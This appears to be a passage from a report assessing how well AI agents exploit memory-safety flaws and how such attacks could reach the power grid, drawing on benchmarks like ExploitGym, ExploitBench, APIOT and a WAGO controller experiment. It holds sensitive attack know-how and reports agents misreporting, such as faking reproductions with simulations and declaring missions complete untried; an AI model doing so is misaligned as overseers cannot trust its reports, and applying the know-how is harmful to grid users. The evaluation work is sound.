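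Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) hides the code and data an attacker would want to use by picking new starting addresses for them each time the program starts. An attacker who guesses an address wrongly will usually just crash the program. Without ASLR, a given build loads its code and data at predictable addresses, which an attacker can look up on their own copy.

The strength of this protection depends on the number of possible positions. If the system picks one of 2ⁿ positions at random after every restart, the chance of at least one correct guess in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. When n is 8, there are 256 positions, and the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. When n is 28, the chance is about one in a million for the same number of attempts.

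Attackers therefore try to learn the addresses from the program itself, for example through an out-of-bounds read that sends back part of its memory. So an exploit for hardened software often needs two flaws, one to reveal the addresses and one to take control.

### The libIEC61850 flaws of July 2026

Four flaws in libIEC61850 became public in July 2026, and all four can crash a program that uses the library. Only one gave code execution, and only in a laboratory build that the tester had deliberately left unhardened.

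That flaw is the heap overflow CVE-2026-49035, which scores 9.2 and belongs on the fourth rung because the exploit worked only with address randomisation off. The stack overflow CVE-2026-50039 scores 8.7 but belongs on the first rung because it affects only availability. Stack overflows can have much more serious effects, as Claroty's exploit for CVE-2022-2972 in the same library showed.

The mismatched lengths in CVE-2026-66364 also cause a crash, with no known data leak. A leak would be serious because it might reveal the addresses an attacker needs to use the heap overflow on a hardened system.

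The heap overflow may allow more than the laboratory result showed. A more skilled attacker might find a way around randomisation, and some relays may not have it.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents get from a crash to code execution. It used 898 real flaws that developers had already fixed. Of these, 520 come from 161 ordinary C and C++ projects, such as the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. Another 185 come from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

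The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs code on a separate target and retrieves a secret stored there. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt to check whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. In a sample of 58 attempts, one of the two models used as judges agreed with human experts every time and the other agreed 56 times.

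With hardening turned off, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, succeeded on 157 flaws, or about 17 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120, or about 13 per cent, and GPT-5.4 on 54. The other four models each succeeded on 15 or fewer. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among its co-authors, and Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview tests.

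Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful attempts with hardening turned on. For the ordinary programs, they enabled canaries and address randomisation. For V8, they also enabled its sandbox, which confines a memory error to one region of the browser's memory.

| Software | Flaws | Mythos Preview, hardening off | Mythos Preview, hardening on | GPT-5.5, hardening off | GPT-5.5, hardening on |
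|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary C and C++ programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Hardening stopped 71 per cent of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Mythos Preview still had working exploits for 45 flaws, about 5 per cent of the whole set. Three of GPT-5.4's 54 exploits still worked, and none of the weaker models' did. This is strong evidence that hardening is worth having but doesn't stop the best agents every time.

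The ordinary programs in ExploitGym are the best match for libIEC61850. Mythos Preview exploited about 21 per cent of their flaws when the usual protections were off and about 5 per cent when they were on. If protocol libraries behave like these programs, a manufacturer that compiles a library without those protections could make an agent about four times as likely to succeed.

The success rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and each model made only one attempt per flaw. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits at the end, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Agents exploited 239 flaws, or 27 per cent, across all models and both time limits.

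Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 69 further cases without using the assigned flaw, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first one. In a few cases, it decided the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched the program for others. An agent that starts from a flaw may therefore find another way in, even if an analyst has correctly concluded that the flaw causes only a crash.

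All these scores come from models with their safety filters off. When OpenAI's default filters were on, they blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2 per cent of runs, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

### ExploitBench and Anthropic's measurements

ExploitGym records only whether the agent reached code execution. ExploitBench also records how far the agent got when it failed, and keeps hardening on throughout. Lee and Brumley gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8 and the patch for each, but no inputs that triggered them. The agent had up to 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action, and three attempts at each flaw.

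The checks involve no AI judge. To prove that it controls memory, for example, an exploit must retrieve a random number that the test has just hidden. The test repeats this with a different memory layout each time, and the exploit must pass every round. An exploit that works only by luck therefore fails. The results date from May 2026:

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Hijacked program flow | Code execution |
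|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the models could trigger flaws, but few could get much further toward a working exploit. The sandbox was the main barrier for the commercially available models, although GPT-5.5 did reach code execution once in OpenAI's harness. Extra turns would probably not have helped much, because many failed attempts ended well before the turn limit.

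In its successful attempts, Mythos Preview usually gained partial control of memory within about 40 turns and reached code execution between turns 110 and 200. Its runs cost $204 on average, including the failures. For most of the 18 flaws, it didn't succeed on every attempt, and it typically succeeded on two of three.

Anthropic's own account, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), came out a week later and adds a second set of runs, in which the harness reminded the model to keep working or to finish in time. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 flaws in those runs. Three of them were not among the original 18, which brings the combined total to 21 of 41. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the makers of the benchmark checked the results.

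One of Mythos Preview's exploits worked almost every time, whereas the published human exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had discussed a similar plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had rejected it as too complicated. Reliability matters to an attacker because a failed attempt may crash the target and alert its owner.

Cheng and colleagues also measured attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in the test and stole a simulated $35 million. Smart contracts don't manage memory the way C programs do, so the result has little bearing on protocol libraries.

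### Scores from June to November 2026

ExploitGym scores have risen since May, though the test conditions have also changed. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a June run by OpenAI in which GPT-5.5 scored about twice as high as it had in May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a new model on 3 September, compares that model with several others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives the score of a version trained for security work, which OpenAI released on 5 November.

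| Date (2026) | Model | ExploitGym score | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 13% | Wang and colleagues |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 26% | Neowin |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Neowin |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | OpenAI |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards | 30.4% | OpenAI |
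| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI |
| November | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | Help Net Security |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Help Net Security |

The scores in this table rise unevenly from 13 to 48.5 per cent. GPT-5.5's score doubled although the model itself did not change, and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber had in June. For the September tests, OpenAI used a revised set of 869 flaws and removed the time limit for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Those two models faced the same conditions, so the gain of 12 percentage points between them is more informative than the overall rise. The percentages don't show how many of the exploits would still work after hardening.

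On ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 per cent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the perfect score may be inflated, because the model may have learned about old browser flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it remembered. Mythos Preview had written its unusually reliable exploit for the same assigned flaw.

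OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39 per cent, well below 100, which suggests that memory helped it on the older set, though some of the new flaws may not allow code execution at all. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent, or 11.5 per cent with looser limits, so the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is large even on flaws that neither model could have remembered.

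OpenAI also asked Astra to find and exploit new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Experts supervised the runs but gave no technical advice. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser exploit, but the experts then found that the test build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the finished attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

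Independent tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, produced more mixed results. Its FrontierCyber benchmark uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of easy challenges and 39 per cent of hard ones, and that neither model solved any in the top category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This suggests that successes like OpenAI's browser result are still far from routine, but it doesn't contradict that result, because the targets and resources differed.

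The largest count of exploits comes from OpenAI's work on Linux. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*, GPT-6 Cyber flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the kernel. OpenAI reproduced 1,726 of them and developed exploits for 948, or 55 per cent of those reproduced. In May, the best model on ExploitGym's kernel tasks had exploited 11 per cent. The two sets of flaws may differ greatly in difficulty, and the November figures are OpenAI's own, but developing 948 exploits would have taken human researchers a great deal of work.

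Even these scores may already be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took in AISI's test on a hardened company network.

### When a crash is enough

A crash in a web browser is usually a nuisance, but it can be more serious on the grid, where availability often matters more than secrecy. A crashed protection IED can't trip its breaker when a fault occurs, and a crashed gateway can cut the operator off from a substation. Many devices restart by themselves, but an attacker can usually crash them again by resending the same message.

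Canaries and address randomisation don't help against an attack meant to disable a relay, because both let the program crash rather than run the attacker's code. Crashing is the right choice for a server that stores passwords, but it still takes a relay out of service.

Causing a crash also takes far less skill. In ExploitBench, all nine models triggered at least a few of the flaws, but only Mythos Preview regularly reached code execution. MiniMax M2.7 triggered 6 of 41 at an average of 77 cents per run. GLM 5.1 triggered 13, and since anyone can download that model, its developer can't block dangerous requests the way OpenAI can with GPT-5.5. Parser flaws may be easier to trigger than these browser flaws, because an overlong copy in a message parser causes a memory error directly. Lee and Brumley found that errors in V8's compiler seldom cause a crash because they produce wrong code instead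 of an immediate memory error.

An attacker who can only crash devices, though, can't forge a measurement or change a protection setting unnoticed. A crash normally leaves nothing behind after a restart, and operators may notice that a device has stopped responding. Code execution could give the attacker lasting and less visible control of the device, so it still matters for a carefully timed attack.

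### Do browser and kernel results carry over?

Browsers and kernels may be poor stand-ins for protocol libraries. A browser runs code from web pages, so an attacker's code can examine memory, do calculations and adjust the attack while it runs. The kernel exploits in these tests start from an account on the target machine. Someone attacking a relay over MMS can only send messages and observe the replies. This makes address randomisation harder to get around, because the replies may never reveal an address.

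There are also more public guides to exploiting V8 than libIEC61850. Lee and Brumley found that public models did best on a type of V8 flaw whose first exploitation steps are well documented. An agent attacking a grid library would have fewer examples to draw on, although general methods for exploiting C programs on Linux would still apply.

Other differences make protocol libraries easier targets. They are much smaller than a browser, have no sandbox comparable to V8's unless the manufacturer adds one, and may run without stack canaries or address randomisation. An agent that can exploit a hardened browser has a good chance of exploiting a simple overflow in an unprotected library.

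The objection doesn't apply to more than half of ExploitGym, because 520 of its flaws are in ordinary C and C++ programs, many of which read complicated data from untrusted sources, as a protocol library does. But most of these programs are fuzzing targets, which the agent attacks through a test driver. Lee and Brumley criticise this approach because a real attacker may have to get through other parts of the program first. A real network message might not reach a flaw that an agent can exploit through the driver.

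A smaller OpenAI test is closer to the problem of attacking a parser. The OpenAI system card describes 14 challenges built around programs that read file formats, in which the agent had the source code and had to find and exploit a flaw. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 5 of the 14 and GPT-5.6 Sol on none. Nearly all the flaws in the wider test, which also covered other kinds of software, were previously unknown, so the agent could hardly have remembered solutions. Programs that read files and programs that read MMS messages both have to check lengths and nested elements, but a file-format attack doesn't require the attacker to maintain a network session. With only 14 challenges, Astra's 36 per cent success rate is also very uncertain.

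Dragos, which sells industrial security, worked with OpenAI to test an OpenAI model on software from the power industry. Help Net Security quotes Rob T. Lee, Dragos's chief AI officer, as saying the model explored a mock power plant and found two unknown flaws in engineering software for protective relays. The flaws exposed protection settings and the logic that trips breakers. Lee doesn't say whether either flaw involved memory. Engineering software also runs on ordinary computers, where an agent can watch a program's memory with a debugger and restart the program within seconds after a crash.

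## Exploits on controllers and other embedded devices

AI agents can help an expert exploit a memory-safety flaw on a real controller, but there is no clear public example of an agent doing it alone. In the most detailed test, which Forescout published in September 2026, Claude adapted an existing exploit to a second controller and needed an expert's help throughout. Agents needed far less help in a study of small emulated devices, but they only had to crash a device or shut it down. Neither test involved a protection relay or a grid protocol library.

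### What changes on a field device

If the invented parser, with its 16-byte name buffer, runs in a controller instead of on a server, an overlong name will probably still crash it. Turning the crash into code execution is harder, mainly because the attacker can see little of what happens inside the device.

On a server, an attacker can run a copy of the program in a debugger, which pauses the program and displays its memory. Controllers usually don't allow this, so the attacker can see only whether the device still responds after each message. The firmware is also closed source, so the attacker has to work from decompiled code, which only approximates the original.

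The processor may also be unfamiliar. *EmbedGym* (2026), which provides virtual circuit boards for AI coding agents, notes that developers build embedded firmware for one chip. The firmware operates the device's circuits through hardware registers, which are addresses connected to physical parts, so it often won't run on an ordinary computer that lacks those parts. Finite State, which sells firmware security, lists emulation problems and processors without established testing tools among the practical barriers to exploitation.

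*ReproBench* (2026) gave agents the CVE number of a known flaw in an internet-connected device and asked for evidence that they had reproduced the flaw. In 45.3 per cent of runs, the agent substituted a simulated reproduction for a real one. Agents succeeded on the real target only with "same-architecture" devices, presumably those with the same type of processor as the agent's computer. A simulation is weak evidence about a device, because the agent may have written the flaw into the simulation.

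Memory is also scarce. *APIOT* (ElZemity, Arief and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical small chip as having 64 to 256 kilobytes of working memory and running a single program. An exploit on a server often ends by opening a command line, where the attacker can use software already installed. This chip has no command line and no other software, so the attacker has to supply every function and fit it into very little memory. Larger controllers and relays may run a full operating system, which makes them more like servers.

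Weak hardening makes these devices easier to exploit. A small chip of this kind can't isolate one part of the program from another, so the attacker's instructions can reach all of the chip's memory as soon as they run. Without address randomisation, an exploit that works on one device should also work on others with the same firmware.

The lack of isolation also makes mistakes more damaging. On a server, a write to the wrong address usually ends one program. On a controller, it can change a hardware register or the permanent storage that holds the firmware. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of destroying the device, the device would have about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of surviving 50 attempts. Nobody has measured the real risk per attempt, and it surely varies between devices. An attacker can practise on a spare, but has to buy the same model with the same firmware.

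### From human-led to autonomous work

A headline about AI hacking a controller can describe very different amounts of human help. The following scale sorts tests by who makes the important decisions:

| Level | Who chooses the target | Who corrects errors | Who decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led | A person | A person, who gives the model separate pieces of work | A person |
| Assisted | A person | The model, with a person stepping in when it gets stuck | A person |
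| Autonomous | The agent, within limits that a person sets | The agent | The agent, or a rule set in advance |

The scale doesn't measure difficulty. An agent may work autonomously on an easy target and need constant help with a hard one.

In the firmware research by Bajaj and colleagues, people had to operate the test equipment and press the agent to check its claims.

Booz Allen's laboratory test on industrial equipment was closer to autonomous. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the operators gave the models only the network's boundaries but required human approval before any physical action. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so the test is weak evidence about exploiting memory-safety flaws.

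### The WAGO experiment

Forescout tested whether AI could adapt an exploit for one WAGO controller to a similar one. An attacker who knew of a flaw in a shared protocol library would have much the same task in adapting an exploit from one vendor's relay to another's.

Claude had a large head start because Forescout had already discovered the flaw, CVE-2021-31886, and written a working exploit for the WAGO 750-852. The flaw is a buffer overflow in the file-transfer service of the Nucleus TCP/IP stack that lets an attacker run code without a password. The researchers gave Claude this exploit, the firmware of a WAGO 750-831, a real 750-831 to test on, and analysis tools including a decompiler. They had no source code and no debugger on the controller.

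The researchers started with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they asked it to find the overflow, it pointed to a different suspected flaw, possibly a new one, which they set aside. In a later session it failed to trace the vulnerable code and produced an exploit that didn't work, although its notes helped in the next session. Claude then crashed the controller, with the researchers steering it away from dead ends and supplying some of the disassembled code.

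Getting code execution took much longer. Claude pursued wrong explanations and decompiled unrelated code. Several sessions reached the limit of the model's context, the amount of text it can consider at once. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 with a context five times as large. They told it to ask for help when it was unsure about the firmware, and showed it where in the code the overflow happened.

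The main obstacle was that the controller erased the attacker's instructions before they could run. Claude had no debugger, which might have revealed this quickly, so it inferred the cause from the timing of the crashes and confirmed it in the disassembled code. After solving this problem, Claude took 12 minutes to go from a test that did nothing to two working programs, each of which made the controller send a network message.

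Kovacs (2026) reported the results in *Experiment* on 1 September. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model use. Those figures exclude the earlier work of confirming the flaw, and the cost also excludes the researcher's time. At $100 an hour, a researcher present throughout the final stage would add about $850, more than the model cost.

The researchers then asked Claude to turn the exploit into an implant, software that would let an attacker control the device remotely. Claude tested increasingly complex programs, and one of them wrote to the controller's permanent storage and disabled the controller for good. This would be a failure for an attacker who wanted hidden, lasting access, but it might satisfy one who only wanted to disable the controller.

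The experiment belongs in the assisted category, towards the human-led end. The researchers chose the target and decided when to change models or start again, and Claude probably wouldn't have got past its errors without them. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the controller, an admission made more credible by the fact that the company sells industrial security.

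So the experiment shows little or no uplift for an expert. Uplift for a novice remains unknown, because a novice couldn't have given Claude the help it needed.

### APIOT and bare-metal devices

Bare-metal devices are small devices that run firmware directly on the chip, without a general-purpose operating system such as Linux. ElZemity and colleagues, at the universities of Kent and Bristol, built APIOT to test whether agents could attack such devices without a person guiding each step. The agent had to find the devices on a network, attack them, block further attacks and check that the block worked. The researchers call the blocking step "patching", but the agent's tools filtered network traffic and didn't repair the firmware.

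Of the 290 runs, 70 tested different protocols and network layouts, 40 introduced delays and data loss, 30 removed a supervising program, and 150 compared five models. The headline success rate of 90 per cent comes from the first group, in which 63 of 70 runs succeeded. Over all 290 runs, the agents succeeded 258 times, or 89 per cent. Median times for successful missions ranged from 3 to 8.5 minutes, depending on the protocol and the network.

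In all seven failures in the first group, the target used CoAP, a lightweight protocol for small devices, and sat behind two other layers of the network. The agent attacked its first device without trouble but usually stalled when it had to work out how to reach the next one.

In the comparison of models, each model had ten attempts at each of three tasks:

| Model | Crash a device, with hints | Crash a device, without hints | Shut a device down in several steps, with hints |
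|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total out of 50 | 50 | 44 | 34 |

The models succeeded in 128 of 150 attempts, or 85.3 per cent. In the shutdown task, the agent had to find the right channel in MQTT, a messaging protocol, and send a shutdown command, so the task doesn't test the exploitation of memory errors. GPT-5.4's ten failures are weak evidence of its skill level, because each time it declared the mission complete after two or three steps without trying the attack. On the two crash tasks, the models succeeded in 94 of 100 attempts.

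These were very easy targets. The firmware was deliberately vulnerable and built on Zephyr, an open source operating system small enough to compile into a chip's firmware. It ran in an emulator that could handle only one chip of the main type at a time, so in networks with several such devices, the rest were short Python programs that imitated crashing and recovering. Attacking a Python program can test whether the agent understands the protocol, but not whether it can cope with a real chip's processor and memory.

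The agent also had a lot of software support. Its 21 tools included one that listed promising targets, several that sent protocol messages and one that checked for a crash. A supervising program, the overseer, stopped the agent from endlessly repeating an action and gave it a new plan every five turns. When ElZemity and colleagues switched the overseer off, successes fell from 30 out of 30 to 27 out of 30, and the average mission took 27.3 turns instead of 21.7. The study includes no comparison without the ready-made tools, which may have mattered more than the overseer.

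APIOT counts as autonomous on the scale because no one intervened during a mission, but a mission required at most a crash or an unauthorised change to the device's controls. ElZemity and colleagues conclude that a lack of expertise no longer prevents attackers from exploiting bare-metal industrial devices, but they limit this conclusion to emulated, intentionally vulnerable firmware and leave open whether it applies to real chips. Their results support only the claim that several current models can crash simple, unprotected devices when someone has built suitable tools for the models.

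### Practising on a digital copy

An agent can avoid damaging its target by practising on a copy. *Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) describes a system of agents that does this for ordinary computer programs. The system obtains the vulnerable program from the target and runs it in isolation as a "digital twin". It then sends the same test messages to the twin and the target, and if the replies match, the agents develop the exploit on the twin. After each crash, they get a record of what went wrong and a fresh twin. They attack the real target only when the exploit works on the twin.

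Andreucci and Castiglione tried this on three programs with memory-safety flaws. They wrote two of the programs themselves, so the models couldn't have memorised a solution. The twin of the Linux program crashed nine times over three runs, and the twin of the Windows program crashed five times over two. Without the twins, those 14 crashes would have hit the target. The third program was a public training exercise, and its twin never crashed. Building the twins took 29.5 minutes of the roughly 17 hours spent on all eight tests, most of which involved no twin.

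This system was also autonomous. People gave it a target's address, and its agents corrected their own errors and decided when to abandon an approach. But its targets were Linux and Windows programs running in virtual machines, and a controller would be much harder to copy. Testing on a copy of the WAGO controller's file-transfer service could have kept the early crashes off the real device, but that copy wouldn't have included the permanent storage that Claude later overwrote. Preventing that loss would have required a copy of the whole device.

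The attacker also needs the firmware. Forescout had the file for the WAGO controller, but some vendors encrypt their updates, as Kanmani found with grid devices. In that case, an attacker might have to extract the firmware from the hardware.

Software copies of embedded devices may become easier to build. *FirmPilot* (2026) uses several agents to recreate the environment a device's firmware needs to run in an emulator. *EmbedGym* simulates both the chip and the parts connected to it, so that agents can test the firmware they write. In one of its examples, faulty firmware compiled and ran normally, and the fault appeared only when the agent interacted with the simulated parts. An agent developing an exploit could use similar feedback.

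Finite State already tests exploits in emulators. More than 70 of its demonstrations appear to have exploited memory corruption, based on its total minus the injection flaws. The firmware came from routers, cars, industrial controllers and bare-metal devices, but the company's press release doesn't break down the exploits by device or describe how much people helped.

### A short lag or a lasting barrier?

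These tests may underestimate what agents can now do on embedded devices, because all of them used models that newer ones have since overtaken:

| Test | Models used | Newer models from the same developers |
|---|---|---|
| WAGO experiment | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| APIOT | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, the Claude models above, GLM 5.1, MiniMax M2.7 |
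| Automation-Exploit | Mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

AI agents' ability to exploit embedded devices may simply lag behind their ability to exploit servers. Much of the help Claude needed in the WAGO experiment was with correcting wrong explanations and tracing code, and newer models do both better on ordinary software. Mythos Preview kept making progress in ExploitGym long after Claude Opus 4.6 had stalled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its two successors took over. According to Help Net Security, the successors formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. Claude needed help with this kind of work on the WAGO controller, though Zero Energy contained Windows computers and no controllers.

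The argument that the barrier will last is based on hardware limits. A better model can't make a controller restart faster or repair one it has destroyed. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a browser at once, but only as many controllers as it owns. The next controller may also have a different chip and firmware, so part of the work must be redone.

Cost is a weak barrier. Adapting the WAGO exploit to ten more controllers at the same rate would take 85 hours and cost about $5,400 in model use, plus the price of the hardware and an expert's time. A government or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford that. The expert's time is the scarcest resource, and better models are likely to reduce how much of it each exploit takes.

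The lag probably depends on the device. There may be hardly any lag for crashes, since APIOT's models already caused them on simple targets and Claude crashed the real WAGO controller long before it achieved code execution. Code execution is likely to follow fairly soon on devices whose firmware an attacker can download and run in an emulator. Devices with encrypted firmware and unusual chips should stay difficult for longer, because the attacker first has to extract the firmware and build a way to test it.

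An agent could prepare part of an exploit for a relay that uses the protocol library libIEC61850 by working on a copy of the library compiled for the relay's type of processor. It would need the relay's firmware or the relay itself to make the final adjustments.

Repeating the WAGO experiment with a current model and no expert help would be a good way to find out how much of the barrier remains. The most useful results would be how many controllers the agent destroyed and, if it failed, where it got stuck. Forescout describes what kinds of help its researchers gave but not how often, so even a repeat with an expert present would be hard to compare with the original.

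## From a compromised device to a physical effect on the grid

AI agents with network access to a controller can often put the equipment it controls into a harmful state. In the most detailed test, the best model did this in 38 of 48 runs, using real controllers and simulated equipment. The grid is a harder target because it can usually lose one device, or even one major line, without anyone losing power. None of the main tests connected agents to a model of a power grid, so there is no direct evidence that an agent could cause a blackout.

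### One device, a local outage and a cascading failure

Taking over one relay is much easier than cutting off a town, and a regional blackout is harder still:

| Level | What happens | Who loses power | How operators recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of one device | The attacker can change a relay's settings or open its breaker | Often nobody | Staff disconnect the device and replace it or reload its software |
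| Local outage | Breakers open on the only lines that supply an area | A district or town | Operators close the breakers again, remotely or on site |
| Cascading failure | The loss of some lines overloads others, which then disconnect too | A region, possibly millions of people | Operators restart power stations and reconnect the network in stages |

Distribution lines, which carry power the last few kilometres to homes, often branch out from a single substation. Opening the breaker at the start of such a line cuts off everyone along it. High-voltage transmission lines form a mesh, so when one breaker opens, the current usually takes another route.

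Suppose three identical lines supply a city that needs 180 megawatts. Each line can carry 100 megawatts and normally carries 60. If an attacker disconnects one line, the other two carry 90 each and the city keeps its full supply. If the attacker disconnects two, the third has to carry 180, so its own protection disconnects it before it overheats, and the city loses all three lines. On a real grid, the current might then move to lines further away and overload those as well.

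Cascades can happen without an attacker. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after several lines in Ohio touched trees and disconnected. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local control room, so the operators didn't realise how serious the situation was. GovAI's $100 billion scenario involves about twice as many people and a longer outage than most people experienced in 2003.

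### The grid's safeguards

Utilities divide their networks into zones, with firewalls between the offices, the control centre and the substations. An attacker who starts on an office computer has to get through several firewalls before sending an MMS message to a relay. GOOSE messages normally stay within one substation's local network, so an attacker needs access to that network to forge them.

Protective relays limit the damage from faults such as a fallen line. A transmission line usually has two main relays, and relays at neighbouring substations act as backup. If the main relays fail to clear a fault, the backup relays disconnect a larger area after a short delay.

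A crashed relay causes no outage by itself. If a line has two faults a year and an attacker disables its protection for one hour, the chance of a fault during that hour is about 1 in 4,400 (two faults in 8,760 hours). To make an outage likely, the attacker would have to keep the relay out of service for much longer, disable many relays at once or cause a fault some other way. An attacker who controls the relay, rather than just crashing it, can open the breaker directly.

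Operators also keep spare capacity. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must survive the loss of any single major line, transformer or generator. If a large power station fails, other stations increase their output. If that isn't enough, relays automatically disconnect some customers, causing local outages to prevent a wider collapse.

These safeguards work best when equipment fails independently. If each of two lines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of service on a given day, the chance of losing both by coincidence is one in a million. An attacker with an exploit that works on the relays of both lines could take them out on the same day. Utilities often buy a line's two main relays from different manufacturers so that a design error can't disable both, but the two products may contain the same protocol library. A flaw in a shared library such as libIEC61850 could therefore expose both relays,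 and relays on other lines, to the same attack.

Staff are the last safeguard, because they can switch a substation to local control, so that its equipment ignores remote commands, and operate the breakers by hand. If an attack disabled remote control at 40 substations and a utility had 10 crews, each needing two hours per site, visiting them all would take eight hours. Physical damage takes far longer to repair, because a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. An attacker who wants a week-long blackout probably has to damage equipment or keep interfering with the recovery.

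### What the tests gave the models

Five tests cover different parts of the route from a network to a physical effect. CritBench covers substation protocols, Frenos's test covers attack planning, and Booz Allen's laboratory exercise covers factory equipment. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents with network access to a real controller could cause lasting harm to a simulated process. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes Cooling Tower, an industrial range built by AISI that requires a seven-step attack.

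| Test | What the model had at the start | What it had to do | Did it need a memory-safety exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos | A description of the target, the available access and the possible actions | Write an attack plan | No, it only had to plan |
| CritBench | Files, recorded traffic or a direct connection to a simulated IED | Answer questions or change the device's state | No, valid messages were enough |
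| PLCBench | A controller's address, a description of the process and some of its readings | Hold the process in a harmful state | No, the controller accepted ordinary writes |
| Booz Allen | The network's boundaries and general directions | Meet eight objectives, including moving equipment | Apparently not, since default passwords and normal commands did most of the work |
| Cooling Tower | A simulated industrial network | Complete seven linked steps | AISI's abstract doesn't specify |

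CritBench and PLCBench gave agents access that an attacker may need a memory-safety exploit to get. The tests can show what an agent might do with that access, but not how likely the agent is to get it.

### Frenos's attack plans

The 90 per cent figure in headlines about Frenos's test, such as Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, applies only to the best three of the ten models tested. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that three of the six frontier models, the most capable on the market, succeeded in 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent of attempts, and the other three in 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 per cent. If each model made the same number of attempts, the average success rate for the six was 57 per cent.

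The remaining four were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best foreign one succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 per cent. Frenos, which sells industrial security, hasn't named any of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell how recent the weaker ones are.

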